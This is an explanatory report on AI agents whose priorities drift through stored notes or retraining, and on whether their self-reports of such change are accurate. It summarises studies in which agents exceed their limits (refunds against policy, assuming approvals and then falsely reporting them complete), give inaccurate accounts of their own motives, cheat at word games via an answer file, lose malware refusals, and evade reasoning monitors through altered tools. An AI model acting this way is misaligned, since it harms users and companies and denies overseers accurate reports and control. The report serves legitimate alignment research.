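# Self-reports of value change in AI agents whose values drift through memory and notes

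## Drift in weights, drift in notes, and what a self-report has to get right

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can do things like send email, edit files or issue refunds. Many agents now also have a memory, where they store notes between sessions about what happened, lessons they drew from it, and sometimes instructions to themselves. Those notes go back into the model's input the next time it runs, and they can change what the agent does. A cautious agent may therefore become bold over the course of a year without anyone retraining the model.

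One can then ask the agent whether its priorities have changed, and if so, how and why. An agent whose priorities shifted through its notes can often open a plain-text record of the shift, whereas a model whose priorities shifted during training has no such record to consult. Reading the record might make the agent's account of itself more trustworthy, or it might just help the agent construct a plausible story. Which happens depends a good deal on how these memories work.

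### How an agent remembers

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its context window, the text it processes at one time. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The context window holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. It empties when a session ends, so the next session starts with the same weights but none of the earlier text, unless software puts some back.

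That software is the memory system. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), "agent memory" covers knowledge that Claude, the company's model, gains from experience and carries across sessions. The term excludes changes to the weights, whatever the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarizes the older turns of a long conversation to free up room. In practice, memory and compaction overlap a little. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, some systems prompt the agent to save important details to its files just before compaction, and a mistaken conclusion can survive a summary after the material it was based on is gone.

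Stored text gets back into the context window in two ways. The software loads a whole file at the start of a session, or the agent (or the software on its behalf) searches a larger store and pulls in the entries that seem relevant.

### The files of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, tools and a folder of notes. It is a useful example because its memory is mostly ordinary text files that the owner can open in an editor. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deployed instances at more than 220,000. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, there is no hidden state, and the model remembers only what is saved to disk.

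| File | What it holds | Who writes it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The log of each conversation | The software, automatically | Through search |
| Daily notes, one file per date | Running observations | The agent | The last two days' after a reset; older ones through search |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions, lessons | The agent, a background pass, the owner | Start of private sessions |
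| USER.md | The user's preferences, as directives | The agent, a background pass, the owner | Start of each session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | The owner and, in practice, the agent | Start of each session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | The owner and the agent | Start of each session |
| DREAMS.md | Summaries of what the background pass changed | The background pass | Never |

Session transcripts are raw traces, or stored step-by-step logs of what the agent saw and did. Most of MEMORY.md is condensed notes, which are summaries, lessons or rules that the agent or a background process has distilled from raw traces. SOUL.md is a self-description file, which the agent reads to learn who it is and what it values. The daily notes are harder to classify. OpenClaw's developers call them raw logs, but the agent chooses what to write in them, so they are already partly condensed.

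By default, a scheduled process that the developers call dreaming moves text from the daily notes and transcripts into MEMORY.md, usually at night. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, it ranks candidate entries by signals such as how often the agent has looked them up and on how many days they recurred. A model then merges duplicates, retires entries that newer ones have replaced, and writes the result to the file. So the text that shapes every private session tends to be text the agent kept using and text furthest removed from the raw traces.

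It is not entirely clear who may write to AGENTS.md. The same page lists the file as written by humans only, but OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the file's default text, contains an instruction to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill (a stored procedure for some task) when the agent learns a lesson. It also contains, near the end, an invitation to add rules as the agent learns what works. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in a lab environment for two weeks, and the agents could modify all of their files, including their operating instructions. "Human only" probably means that the automatic pipeline doesn't edit AGENTS.md, while the agent itself can still edit it during a session.

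SOUL.md has no such ambiguity. The closing note in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the words "This file is yours to evolve", and a line above it contains an instruction to tell the user about any change. That amounts to a standing request for a self-report, but a model may follow or overlook it like any other line in its prompt.

### Two agents that offer refunds early

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent of this kind. On the first day, AGENTS.md contains the owner's rule, "refund only when policy allows", and the agent follows it. Over the following weeks, its daily notes fill up with tickets and customer ratings, and it stores a lesson from them in MEMORY.md, "refunded customers rate us highly". Later, while tidying its instructions, it replaces the owner's rule with its own, "offer refunds early". From then on, it offers refunds to customers who haven't asked for them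 and whom the policy doesn't cover.

No single step here looks alarming. The lesson is probably a true observation, but it doesn't show whether the owner cares more about ratings than money. Only the rule turns it into a priority, and the rule has replaced the owner's instruction. AAIF warns that an observation can gain too much authority this way when approved instructions and the agent's own inferences share a store without a clear distinction.

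Another support agent keeps no notes but starts out with the same restraint. The company then fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on past support conversations, giving more weight to those that customers rated highly. Customers rated conversations with quick refunds highly, so the training pushes the model toward giving them. By the end, both agents treat customers the same way.

The note-keeping agent has undergone note drift, a change in priorities caused by stored text loaded into an agent's context while its weights stay the same. Researchers have measured note drift in real agents, though the invented case is simpler. The retrained agent has undergone weight drift, a change in priorities caused by further training of the weights.

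### What changed, and what answers

When someone asks the retrained agent whether it has changed, it answers using the same weights that the training changed. The new model contains no copy of the old one for comparison. Training that changed how the model handles refunds may also have changed how it describes handling them.

The note-keeping agent still runs the same model that held back refunds on day one, and only a line in its notes has changed. The owner can print that line, or put the old one back and expect something close to the old behavior. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, notes that external memory is easier to inspect, correct and roll back than weights are. The philosopher Holly Lewis observes in *Autoreflection* (2026) that an OpenClaw agent reads and rewrites its own description in a loop open to inspection, whereas a human self-image forms and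 operates in private.

The model reports on itself with its notes loaded, though, so the notes can affect how it describes itself as well as how it behaves. When the note-keeping agent explains its approach to refunds, "offer refunds early" is in its context window and can influence the explanation just as it influences the refunds. Shapira and colleagues use "values" in a way that fits this, to mean an agent's behavioral tendencies and constraints, which come partly from the provider's training and partly from the owner's instruction files, permissions and settings. If that definition extends to files the agent has rewritten itself, the note-keeping agent's values changed without any change to its model.

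An agent's priorities may also shift when its notes stay the same but its model changes. OpenClaw runs on any model, so an owner can swap in a new one and keep the old files. Even a complete history of those files would not show the shift. The contrast between the two support agents holds only as long as the note-keeping agent stays on one model.

### Current notes and the change log

Suppose the note-keeping agent is asked whether its values have changed, and it opens AGENTS.md and finds "offer refunds early". It can tell from this what it now aims to do, but not that the rule is three weeks old, because the file would be identical if its owner had written that line on the first day.

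"The agent's notes" can mean either the current notes or the change log. The current notes are the stored text the agent loads now, which shapes its present behavior. The change log is the dated history of edits to the notes, whether by the agent or anyone else. Together with the logs of past actions, they make up the record. The agent can use its current notes to report what it values now, but to see a change it also needs at least one earlier version, and overwriting the file destroys that version.

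OpenClaw leans toward overwriting. Under the *AGENTS.md template*, when a preference changes, the agent immediately replaces the old directive in USER.md so that contradictory directives don't accumulate. In August 2026, OpenClaw still had the agent put an observation date and a status before each directive. By November, the template asked for current directives only, without dates or status, because every character counts toward a 4,000-character budget. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* likewise warns owners against letting SOUL.md become "a changelog". According to OpenClaw, a history that only grows also reliably leads models to answer from the outdated entry. These practices suit an assistant that has to act on the right preference today, but they discard the history that anyone asking the agent about its past would need.

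Some history survives elsewhere, in patches:

- The template asks the agent to keep useful dated history in the daily notes.
- Each rewrite by the dreaming pass leaves behind a stored copy of the earlier version and a summary in DREAMS.md. That summary is for human readers and never loads into the agent's context, so an agent with file access would have to go and look for it.
- The system also logs writes to the memory files, but OpenClaw keeps only the latest tracked write.
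- In a design plan, OpenClaw's *memory provenance*, the developers acknowledge that the agent's direct edits to MEMORY.md and USER.md lack a reliable trail for individual entries.
- Full version history through the tool git is something OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends but does not require.

In the refund example, DREAMS.md would hold no record of the change, because the agent edited AGENTS.md directly and the dreaming pass handles only MEMORY.md and USER.md. The old rule could still appear in the transcript of the session in which the agent made the change, in a daily note if the agent wrote one, or in a git snapshot if someone took one while the old rule was in place. An agent that answers from its startup files would see none of these, except perhaps a daily note from the past two days.

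Other designs keep old facts. AAIF describes a system, Headroom, that supports chains of superseded facts, in which each new fact points back to the one it replaced. But a history on disk helps only if it reaches the agent's context window, and often it doesn't. Lorica reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test, but automatically selected only six memory entries before each task. It selected the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available. OpenClaw truncates the loaded copy of MEMORY.md when the file outgrows its budget, but leaves the copy on disk whole. An auditor who reads the full folder may therefore see text that is missing from the context window the agent answers from.

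### What a self-report can answer, and from where

A self-report of change is the agent's own answer to whether its priorities have changed, how, and why. For the note-keeping agent, the right answers are easy to state. It went from refunding within policy to offering refunds before anyone asks, because it connected refunds with high ratings and wrote itself a rule.

The agent can get some of these answers right and others wrong. By comparing two versions of AGENTS.md, it could answer the first two correctly and then attribute the change to a new company policy that never existed. It could also see that the text changed and wrongly conclude that its priorities did. If it had only reworded the owner's rule, and every refund decision had stayed the same, its values would not have drifted. The "why" also contains two questions. The first is why the agent wrote the line, which depends on what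 happened in one past session, and a transcript may help answer it. The second is why the agent now refunds early, and any answer to that is a claim about how the line affects the model.

An agent can arrive at its answers in three ways. It can read the record. It can infer its priorities from its behavior, as an outsider would, by looking at which tickets ended in a refund. Or it can introspect, which here means drawing on the model's internal states instead of on text about the agent or observations of its conduct. The retrained agent can read about its change only if someone gives it the training data or a description of the training, but it can use the other two methods, at least in principle. Reading and inferring overlap somewhat, since the record includes logs of past actions. The difference is whether the agent adopts a statement it finds there ("switched to early refunds in May")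 or works out the priority from a pattern in the tickets.

Lewis retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that shows why acting can reveal something introspection can't. Someone swallows a pill that either does nothing or takes away the power of speech, and it feels the same either way. The person can find out which pill it was only by trying to speak. Similarly, an agent unsure whether it is generous with refunds could work through a sample ticket. But the person already knows that they could speak before, while the agent may not know how it used to handle such tickets. The sample ticket shows only what the agent does today, so to find out whether its behavior has changed, it has to go back to the logs.

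### Tracking and rationalization

An agent might report "I've become more generous with refunds" because its weights changed, because its notes changed, or only because an agent in its position would be likely to write that. The report reads the same in all three cases. Two definitions help to separate them.

A self-report tracks a change if it would have been different had the change not happened. Suppose the note-keeping agent has a twin whose owner wrote "offer refunds early" on the first day and never edited it, and someone asks both the same leading question, "How have your priorities shifted since you started?" If both reply that experience has taught them to be more generous, the note-keeping agent's answer is true but does not track the change, because it would have given the same answer without one. A report can track a change indirectly, as when an agent reads an accurate change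 log and repeats what it finds. A report can also track only part of a change. For instance, an agent may be right that a change occurred but give a reason it would have given whatever the cause.

A rationalization is a plausible reason given for a behavior or change that had a different cause. Suppose the note-keeping agent says it offers refunds early because this builds long-term trust. Early refunds may well build trust, but the explanation is a rationalization, because the ratings led the agent to offer them and trust played no part. Rationalizations are hard to catch by fact-checking because everything in them can be true except the claim about cause. Confabulation is the broader term for a false account of one's own past or motives, given without intent to deceive.

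A small episode from *Agents of Chaos* shows how an agent reading a record of its conduct can end up supplying a motive for it. One night a researcher complained that an agent named Ash kept blaming the researcher for emails that arrived empty. Ash apologized and, after some prodding, got its email tool to work. The next morning, the researcher asked Ash in a private channel whether it remembered the conversation, and Ash did not. The researcher then posted the transcript, and Ash explained its conduct, saying in part that the email system had been flaky and "I didn't want to admit it, so I deflected".

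Part of that came directly from the night's transcript, in which Ash had already described its behavior as deflecting. The reluctance to admit a fault did not appear there. It might be a fair reading of the exchange, or just a motive that people usually have in such stories. Shapira and colleagues caution that they use words like "believed" only for observable behavior and self-reports. The transcript can't support a stronger claim, because the morning session had no memory of the night before and was reading the same text that the researcher could read.

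## How accumulated notes change an agent's behavior while its weights stay fixed

Asking an agent whether its priorities have changed makes sense only if stored text can change them. Researchers have tested whether it can by keeping a model's weights fixed and varying what it loads into its context. The models' behavior changed in every experiment, sometimes greatly, but the experiments differ widely in how realistic the notes were and how well they isolated the cause.

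### Coding lessons and malware requests

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended, harmful outcomes. One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts into notes and reads them before new attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and practiced for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent solved 60% of the problems with the notes and 46% without them.

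The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% of requests to 20.6%, so with the notes, many replies neither refused nor produced working malware.

It is odd that lessons from fixing bugs have this effect, and part of it may come from the wording around them. Before the practice rounds, the model's instructions were one sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also encouraged it to use the strategies and memories to complete the current task. A run with the same encouragement and some irrelevant notes would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the lessons. The effect also appeared in an agent with a different memory system and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose refusals on the same test fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

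### Following the ratings

Shao and colleagues produced behavior very like that of the invented support agent that learned to offer refunds early. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, a model received a new request along with a memory of six past interactions, three successful and three failed. The actions that had earned high ratings in those interactions would now hurt the user or the company. The table gives the number of unsafe responses in one run, as judged by an AI. For each model, the AI judge's verdicts differed from a human judge's on at most two of the 40 cases.

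| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

When the memory was empty, no model gave a single unsafe response.

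In one failure, a customer asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about the exchange policy, and the model refunded the customer's latest order. In another, a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, and the model suggested rest, water and deep breathing. Its memory listed a 99% success rate for reassuring people and 1% for sending them to the emergency room.

Those figures also show how heavily the researchers skewed the histories. Real logs would rarely be so lopsided, so the table shows what notes can do to a model but gives little evidence of how often they do it. The prompt mattered too, because it defined a successful interaction as one that the user rated 90 or higher. The runs with an empty memory used the same definition, so the failures required both the goal of high ratings and a record of what earns them.

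### Sudden and gradual decline

In a more lifelike version of the service scenario, Shao and colleagues started the agent with an empty memory. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played the customers and another played the support agent, whose memory stored each rating it received. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

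Weight drift looked different when the researchers ran Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes its own coding problems and trains on solving them, for 200 steps. They tested the models on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses fell gradually. The training data consisted of ordinary coding tasks, so a model retrained this way would have no incident to report even if it were shown every problem it had trained on.

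A single refund might have started the support agent's change in behavior. If so, a correct self-report could name the memory entry, the customer's request and the rating, and say that the agent has favored refunds ever since. The agent's owner could check this by deleting the entry and repeating the test requests.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. The sudden collapse comes from one model in one scenario, and with only ten test requests, each one changes the rate by ten percentage points. The comparison also involves different models and different tests. By round 60, the agent had more than 50 earlier interactions in its store, and these may have brought it close to the change before the refund triggered it. If so, a self-report that blamed only the refund would be true but would omit most of the cause.

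### Private preferences in professional work

An agent can also drift because of notes about its user. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how preferences from a user's private life affect unrelated work tasks. In one example, the memory records that the user skims novels. The user then asks the agent to merge a large product catalog into a live system, and the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" when it should be "comprehensive".

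Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios. The memories express one of five traits (impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, self-reliance), and the tasks come from seven professional fields. Each model did every task with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones. For each task, the researchers listed the settings that mattered. The degradation rate is the fraction of those settings that moved from their no-memory value toward a worse one. Across eight models, the rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones.

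Dabas and colleagues stress that these are worst-case figures. An AI pipeline rewrote each scenario over several attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. So the shared wording accounted for much of the effect in at least one model, and the preference itself accounted for the rest.

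Memory software can make matters worse. In tests, three widely used memory systems often dropped the personal context of a preference when storing it. For example, "eats quickly" can become something like "prefers quick, surface-level checks", and an agent that later reads this can't tell that the preference is about meals.

The researchers also examined Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it chose a setting. They first recorded how this activity changed when instructions explicitly told the model to be, for example, impatient. Biased memories pushed the activity in the same direction even though they contained no instructions, so a remark about novels seems to affect this model rather like an instruction to be impatient. When the researchers pushed the activity back the other way, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls.

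### Ordinary adaptation without an attacker

In the experiments with ratings and private preferences, the researchers mostly supplied the memories. In *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own. The agent was a personal assistant to a fictional user with linked email, calendar, health and bank records. It first did five everyday tasks, received feedback, and could revise one part of itself: its operating instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then froze the agent and gave it five test tasks that it could complete safely. An otherwise identical agent that had never revised anything took the same tests.

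The experiment used three models and 48 task sequences, for a total of 720 tests. The agents that had revised themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, while their twins never did.

That zero partly reflects how the tests were chosen, because the researchers searched for tests that the twin would pass and the revised agent would fail. Across every version of the tests that the search tried, the revised agents failed 1,105 out of 3,435 times (32%) and the twins failed 833 times (24%). Even this gap may be inflated, since the search kept rewriting tasks to make the results differ. The results suggest that ordinary self-revision made these agents somewhat less safe, and that with some effort one can find tests that an agent fails because of its revisions.

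After some paperwork tasks, one agent wrote a rule into AGENTS.md that every benefits or insurance output must include the user's full member ID and group number. It later put those numbers and the user's bank details into a casual note to a friend about dinner. The user had asked for these details, so the rule was not the only reason to include them, but the twin withheld them. Another agent wrote "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds" and later stated in a message about a vendor that internal approvals were complete.

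One memory entry was an instruction to present reconstructed information confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence. An agent explaining its own past from patchy records would also be reconstructing information, and could leave out the caveats if it followed such a rule. Even in the test, the agent did not fully follow the instruction, as its draft briefing still mentioned that no meeting minutes existed.

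Shao and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same problem. They gave models 30 tasks that depended on broken tools and counted how often the models made up a result. With a memory of earlier task plans, the rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder and from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1. Each increase amounts to only three more cases, so it could easily be chance.

### Whether agents mention the notes that moved them

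In the service case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its notes when it explained its decision. It justified the refund by its 99.5% success rate and cited by number a log entry in which an earlier customer had asked about the return policy, received a refund and given a rating of 99 out of 100.

However, the prompt had asked for a justification, and the entries came with numbers, so citing one was easy. Gemini also didn't always cite them accurately. In the gunshot case, it cited two entries for the poor record of emergency-room advice, but one was about a referral to general surgery. Claude Sonnet 4, facing a similar gunshot case, acknowledged the low ratings for emergency-room advice and told the user to call for help anyway. A model can therefore mention a note without following it.

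Dabas and colleagues scored the settings the models chose, not whether their reasoning mentioned the memory. Their scores therefore don't show whether an agent would attribute its choice to the memory, which is the question that matters most here. An agent that picked "quick" validation might explain that the user likes speed, which would at least point to the right note, or it might say that the merge looked routine. When the models were free to reply in words, most went straight to the tool call. Of the seven models tested this way, only Kimi K2.5 asked for clarification in more than about a tenth of its responses.

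Das and colleagues examined the reasoning in 480 traces from Kimi K2.5. Unsupported claims remained in 69.6% of the revised agents' traces, against 43.3% of their twins', and the revised agents overrode a safety boundary they had recognized in 39.2% of traces, against 20.8%. So the revisions changed the agents' reasoning as well as their behavior. But the AI annotator was told to mark where the reasoning relied on an instruction without guessing whether the agent had written that instruction itself, so the counts can't measure how often agents traced their choices to their own rules.

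An agent's reasoning may look innocent when the fault is in the code of a tool it calls. One agent, for example, had rebuilt a tool so that it hid sensitive data only on request. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs when the agents had revised their instructions, but only 54.8% when they had revised their tools.

### A change of values, a habit or obedience

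*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes text games that had a way to cheat planted in them. In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 20 runs of ten Wordle games in a row, with access to a folder that held a file with the answer. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

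The full history of earlier games stayed in these agents' context windows and they wrote no notes, so the result is at most closely related to note drift. It does show that an agent's past behavior can affect its later behavior while its weights stay fixed. In one later game, Gemini's reasoning refers to its success with the file in the previous game.

Roth and colleagues call the cheating "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign that it was deliberate. It may well have been, but deliberate cheating does not require new values. The instructions asked the models to win and did not forbid reading other files. After the first cheat, the context contained both the location of the answer and a precedent for using it. In a separate experiment, models cheated less when the file was harder to find, so knowing where to look probably explains part of the repetition. To separate the effect of knowing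 the location from the effect of the precedent, one could give a fresh model the file's location but no history of cheating and see whether it cheats as often.

The same doubt applies to the other experiments. An agent that refunds too freely may have come to care more about ratings than about policy. It may have wanted high ratings from the start and learned a new way to get them. Or it may be deferring to a stored preference that it takes to be its owner's. All three would count as value change in the broad sense used earlier, but the correct answer to "why did you change?" would be different in each case.

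The private-preference results look most like obedience, with the agent applying the user's taste for speed too widely. If the agent said it had become careless, it would describe its behavior correctly but mistake the source. The support agents seem more to have learned a method, since the goal of high ratings was in their prompt from the start. Claude Sonnet 4 chose badly in all ten service cases but in none of the ten finance cases, which is evidence against ratings having become its overriding concern. The finance cases were an imperfect comparison, though, because one involved stealing from a grandmother and the memory contained no recommendation to steal.

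The coding agent had no history of writing malware and no stored preference for it, so its lost refusals don't fit any of this neatly. Its restraint weakened, which is closer to what people usually fear when they talk about an AI's values drifting. The rule that turned "approval needed" into assumed approval is also hard to dismiss as a habit, because the agent wrote it and it settles a conflict between finishing the job and asking permission.

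One rough test of whether agents go wrong because they treat notes as orders is to tell them that the notes are not orders and see whether they behave better. Shao and colleagues added a line saying that memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself. Unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, and the coding agent's refusals of malware requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss in bug fixing. Dabas and colleagues used a similar warning to ignore irrelevant memories, which cut GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the memories were neutral.

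Some of the drift was therefore deference that a sentence could undo, but most of it remained. The remainder could be a real shift in priorities, or the models may be bad at disregarding text in front of them. Deleting the note would not distinguish between these explanations, because the old behavior should return either way. A better test would keep the refund history but change the owner's stated goal from high ratings to strict compliance with policy. An agent that had only learned a method for pleasing customers should then stop using it.

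## What models can report when the change is in their weights

The support agent that changed through retraining has no notes on how it came to refund so freely. Fine-tuning runs a model on one example after another and adjusts its weights slightly each time, so that outputs like those in the examples become more likely. The new weights overwrite the old ones, and the model keeps no log of the examples or the adjustments. To report the change, it has to introspect, infer the change from its own behavior, or guess.

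A model may keep some memory of its training, since its weights can retain traces of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six batches of facts, one after another, with each fact tied to particular names. A simple classifier could tell early names from late ones by the model's internal activity about 90% of the time. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could report which batch a name belonged to with about 80% accuracy. However, the experiment tested facts rather than priorities, and the model needed special training to report on them. A model may also have read about its predecessors in its training data, but that data is unlikely to cover a company's private retraining of a support agent.

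### Describing a trained-in habit

Models can report some of what training has done to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as taking risks, without describing it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models could then report the new tendency with no examples of it in their context windows. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites the example of a model fine-tuned on insecure code that can state "The code I write is insecure". Betley and colleagues called this ability behavioral self-awareness.

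In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models. In one, they trained a model on examples of choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one, then asked it questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All of its answers fit its training. The figure was 85% after training on insecure code, and between 56% and 66% after training on a game in which the model had to coax a secret word out of another player.

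The researchers produced these answers by adding a minimal adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a single layer of the models. The self-descriptions remained even when the researchers replaced the adapter with one fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. But the pattern for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the pattern for insecure code, and neither had much effect on the other task, so the answers don't seem to come from a general ability to inspect oneself. Training may simply push the model toward the concept of risk, which then affects both the lottery it picks and the word it uses to describe itself. Plunkett and colleagues accept this as a possible reading of the original result.

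A report produced this way still tracks the change, because a model without the training would have answered differently. But the behavior and the description may be two separate effects of the same training, and other training might produce one without the other.

### Models made worse and then better

Fine-tuning a model on data that is bad in one narrow way, such as insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) induced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code to change them back.

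At each stage, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, generated ten responses to each and had an AI judge score the most harmful one. They also asked the model to rate itself on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Some questions asked directly for a word or a number. For indirect questions, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then checked which language it used. Both scores in the table run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and each cell lists the scores for the original, misaligned and realigned versions in that order.

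| Model and training data | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.69 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.67 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.65 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.51 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.28 → 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.35 → 0.23 |

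Self-ratings averaged 0.04 before the bad training, 0.53 after it, and 0.19 after recovery. Every model rated itself worse after the bad training, and the full-size GPT-4.1's self-ratings also tracked its recovery closely. The smaller models' self-ratings were less reliable during recovery. The nano model trained on trivia rated itself almost as well as it had originally, though its harmfulness had barely fallen. The mini model trained on code became much less harmful, but its self-rating didn't change.

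The measurements may explain part of this. The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses, so a model that has mostly recovered but still gives an occasional harmful response will score badly. That could account for why the nano model's rating seems too favorable, but it hardly explains why the mini model's rating stayed flat.

A follow-up that shares an author with the earlier paper is less encouraging. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model 150 times whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when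 these three models answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful response to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

Even these three models rated themselves somewhat worse than the original on the graded scales (0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04), so the answer depends a lot on how one asks. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own harmful responses next to an alternative, it picked its own as more likely only 14% of the time.

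Weckauff and colleagues also offer an explanation of the accurate reports that doesn't require introspection. Training on harmful advice may teach the model to act like a malicious character, which would say it is malicious when asked. This would also explain inaccurate reports, if some training data changes how the character acts without changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, the internal patterns for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly independent in every model.

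### Twenty-five models and their human raters

Misalignment is a drastic change, and the questions about it were blunt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) looked at subtler traits. Earlier studies had given models human personality tests, which might fail just because the traits they measure don't suit a language model. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

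The answers were consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected the models' responses to 20 everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlation at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

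The correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters placed it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

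This finding and the GPT-4.1 results can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Contreras compared models with each other. If one model consistently underrates its caution and another overrates its own, their self-ratings can put them in the wrong order, even if each would rate itself higher after becoming more cautious. Vaugrante and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, so a consistent bias largely cancels out. The changes they produced were also much bigger than the usual difference between two commercial assistants. The retrained support agent has become only a little too generous with refunds, so its change is probably closer to those smaller differences, which are harder to detect from self-reports.

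### No former self to compare with

Researchers made all of the before-and-after comparisons described so far. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the three versions of each model present-tense questions, such as "Do you view yourself as good or evil?", and compared the answers. They did not ask the realigned models whether they had ever been worse. The misaligned model's self-rating of 0.69 shows a change only when compared with the earlier 0.01, which that model cannot access. One question in the lottery experiment began "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way", so the model only had to supply the direction of the change. None of these experiments shows a model detecting, without being told, that it used to be different.

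Models do much worse when they aren't told where to look. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have many odd behaviors, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling, then asked them general questions about their unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models of three sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, described the trained-in behavior less than 10% of the time. An owner who suspects drift but doesn't know what kind has to ask the same sort of general question.

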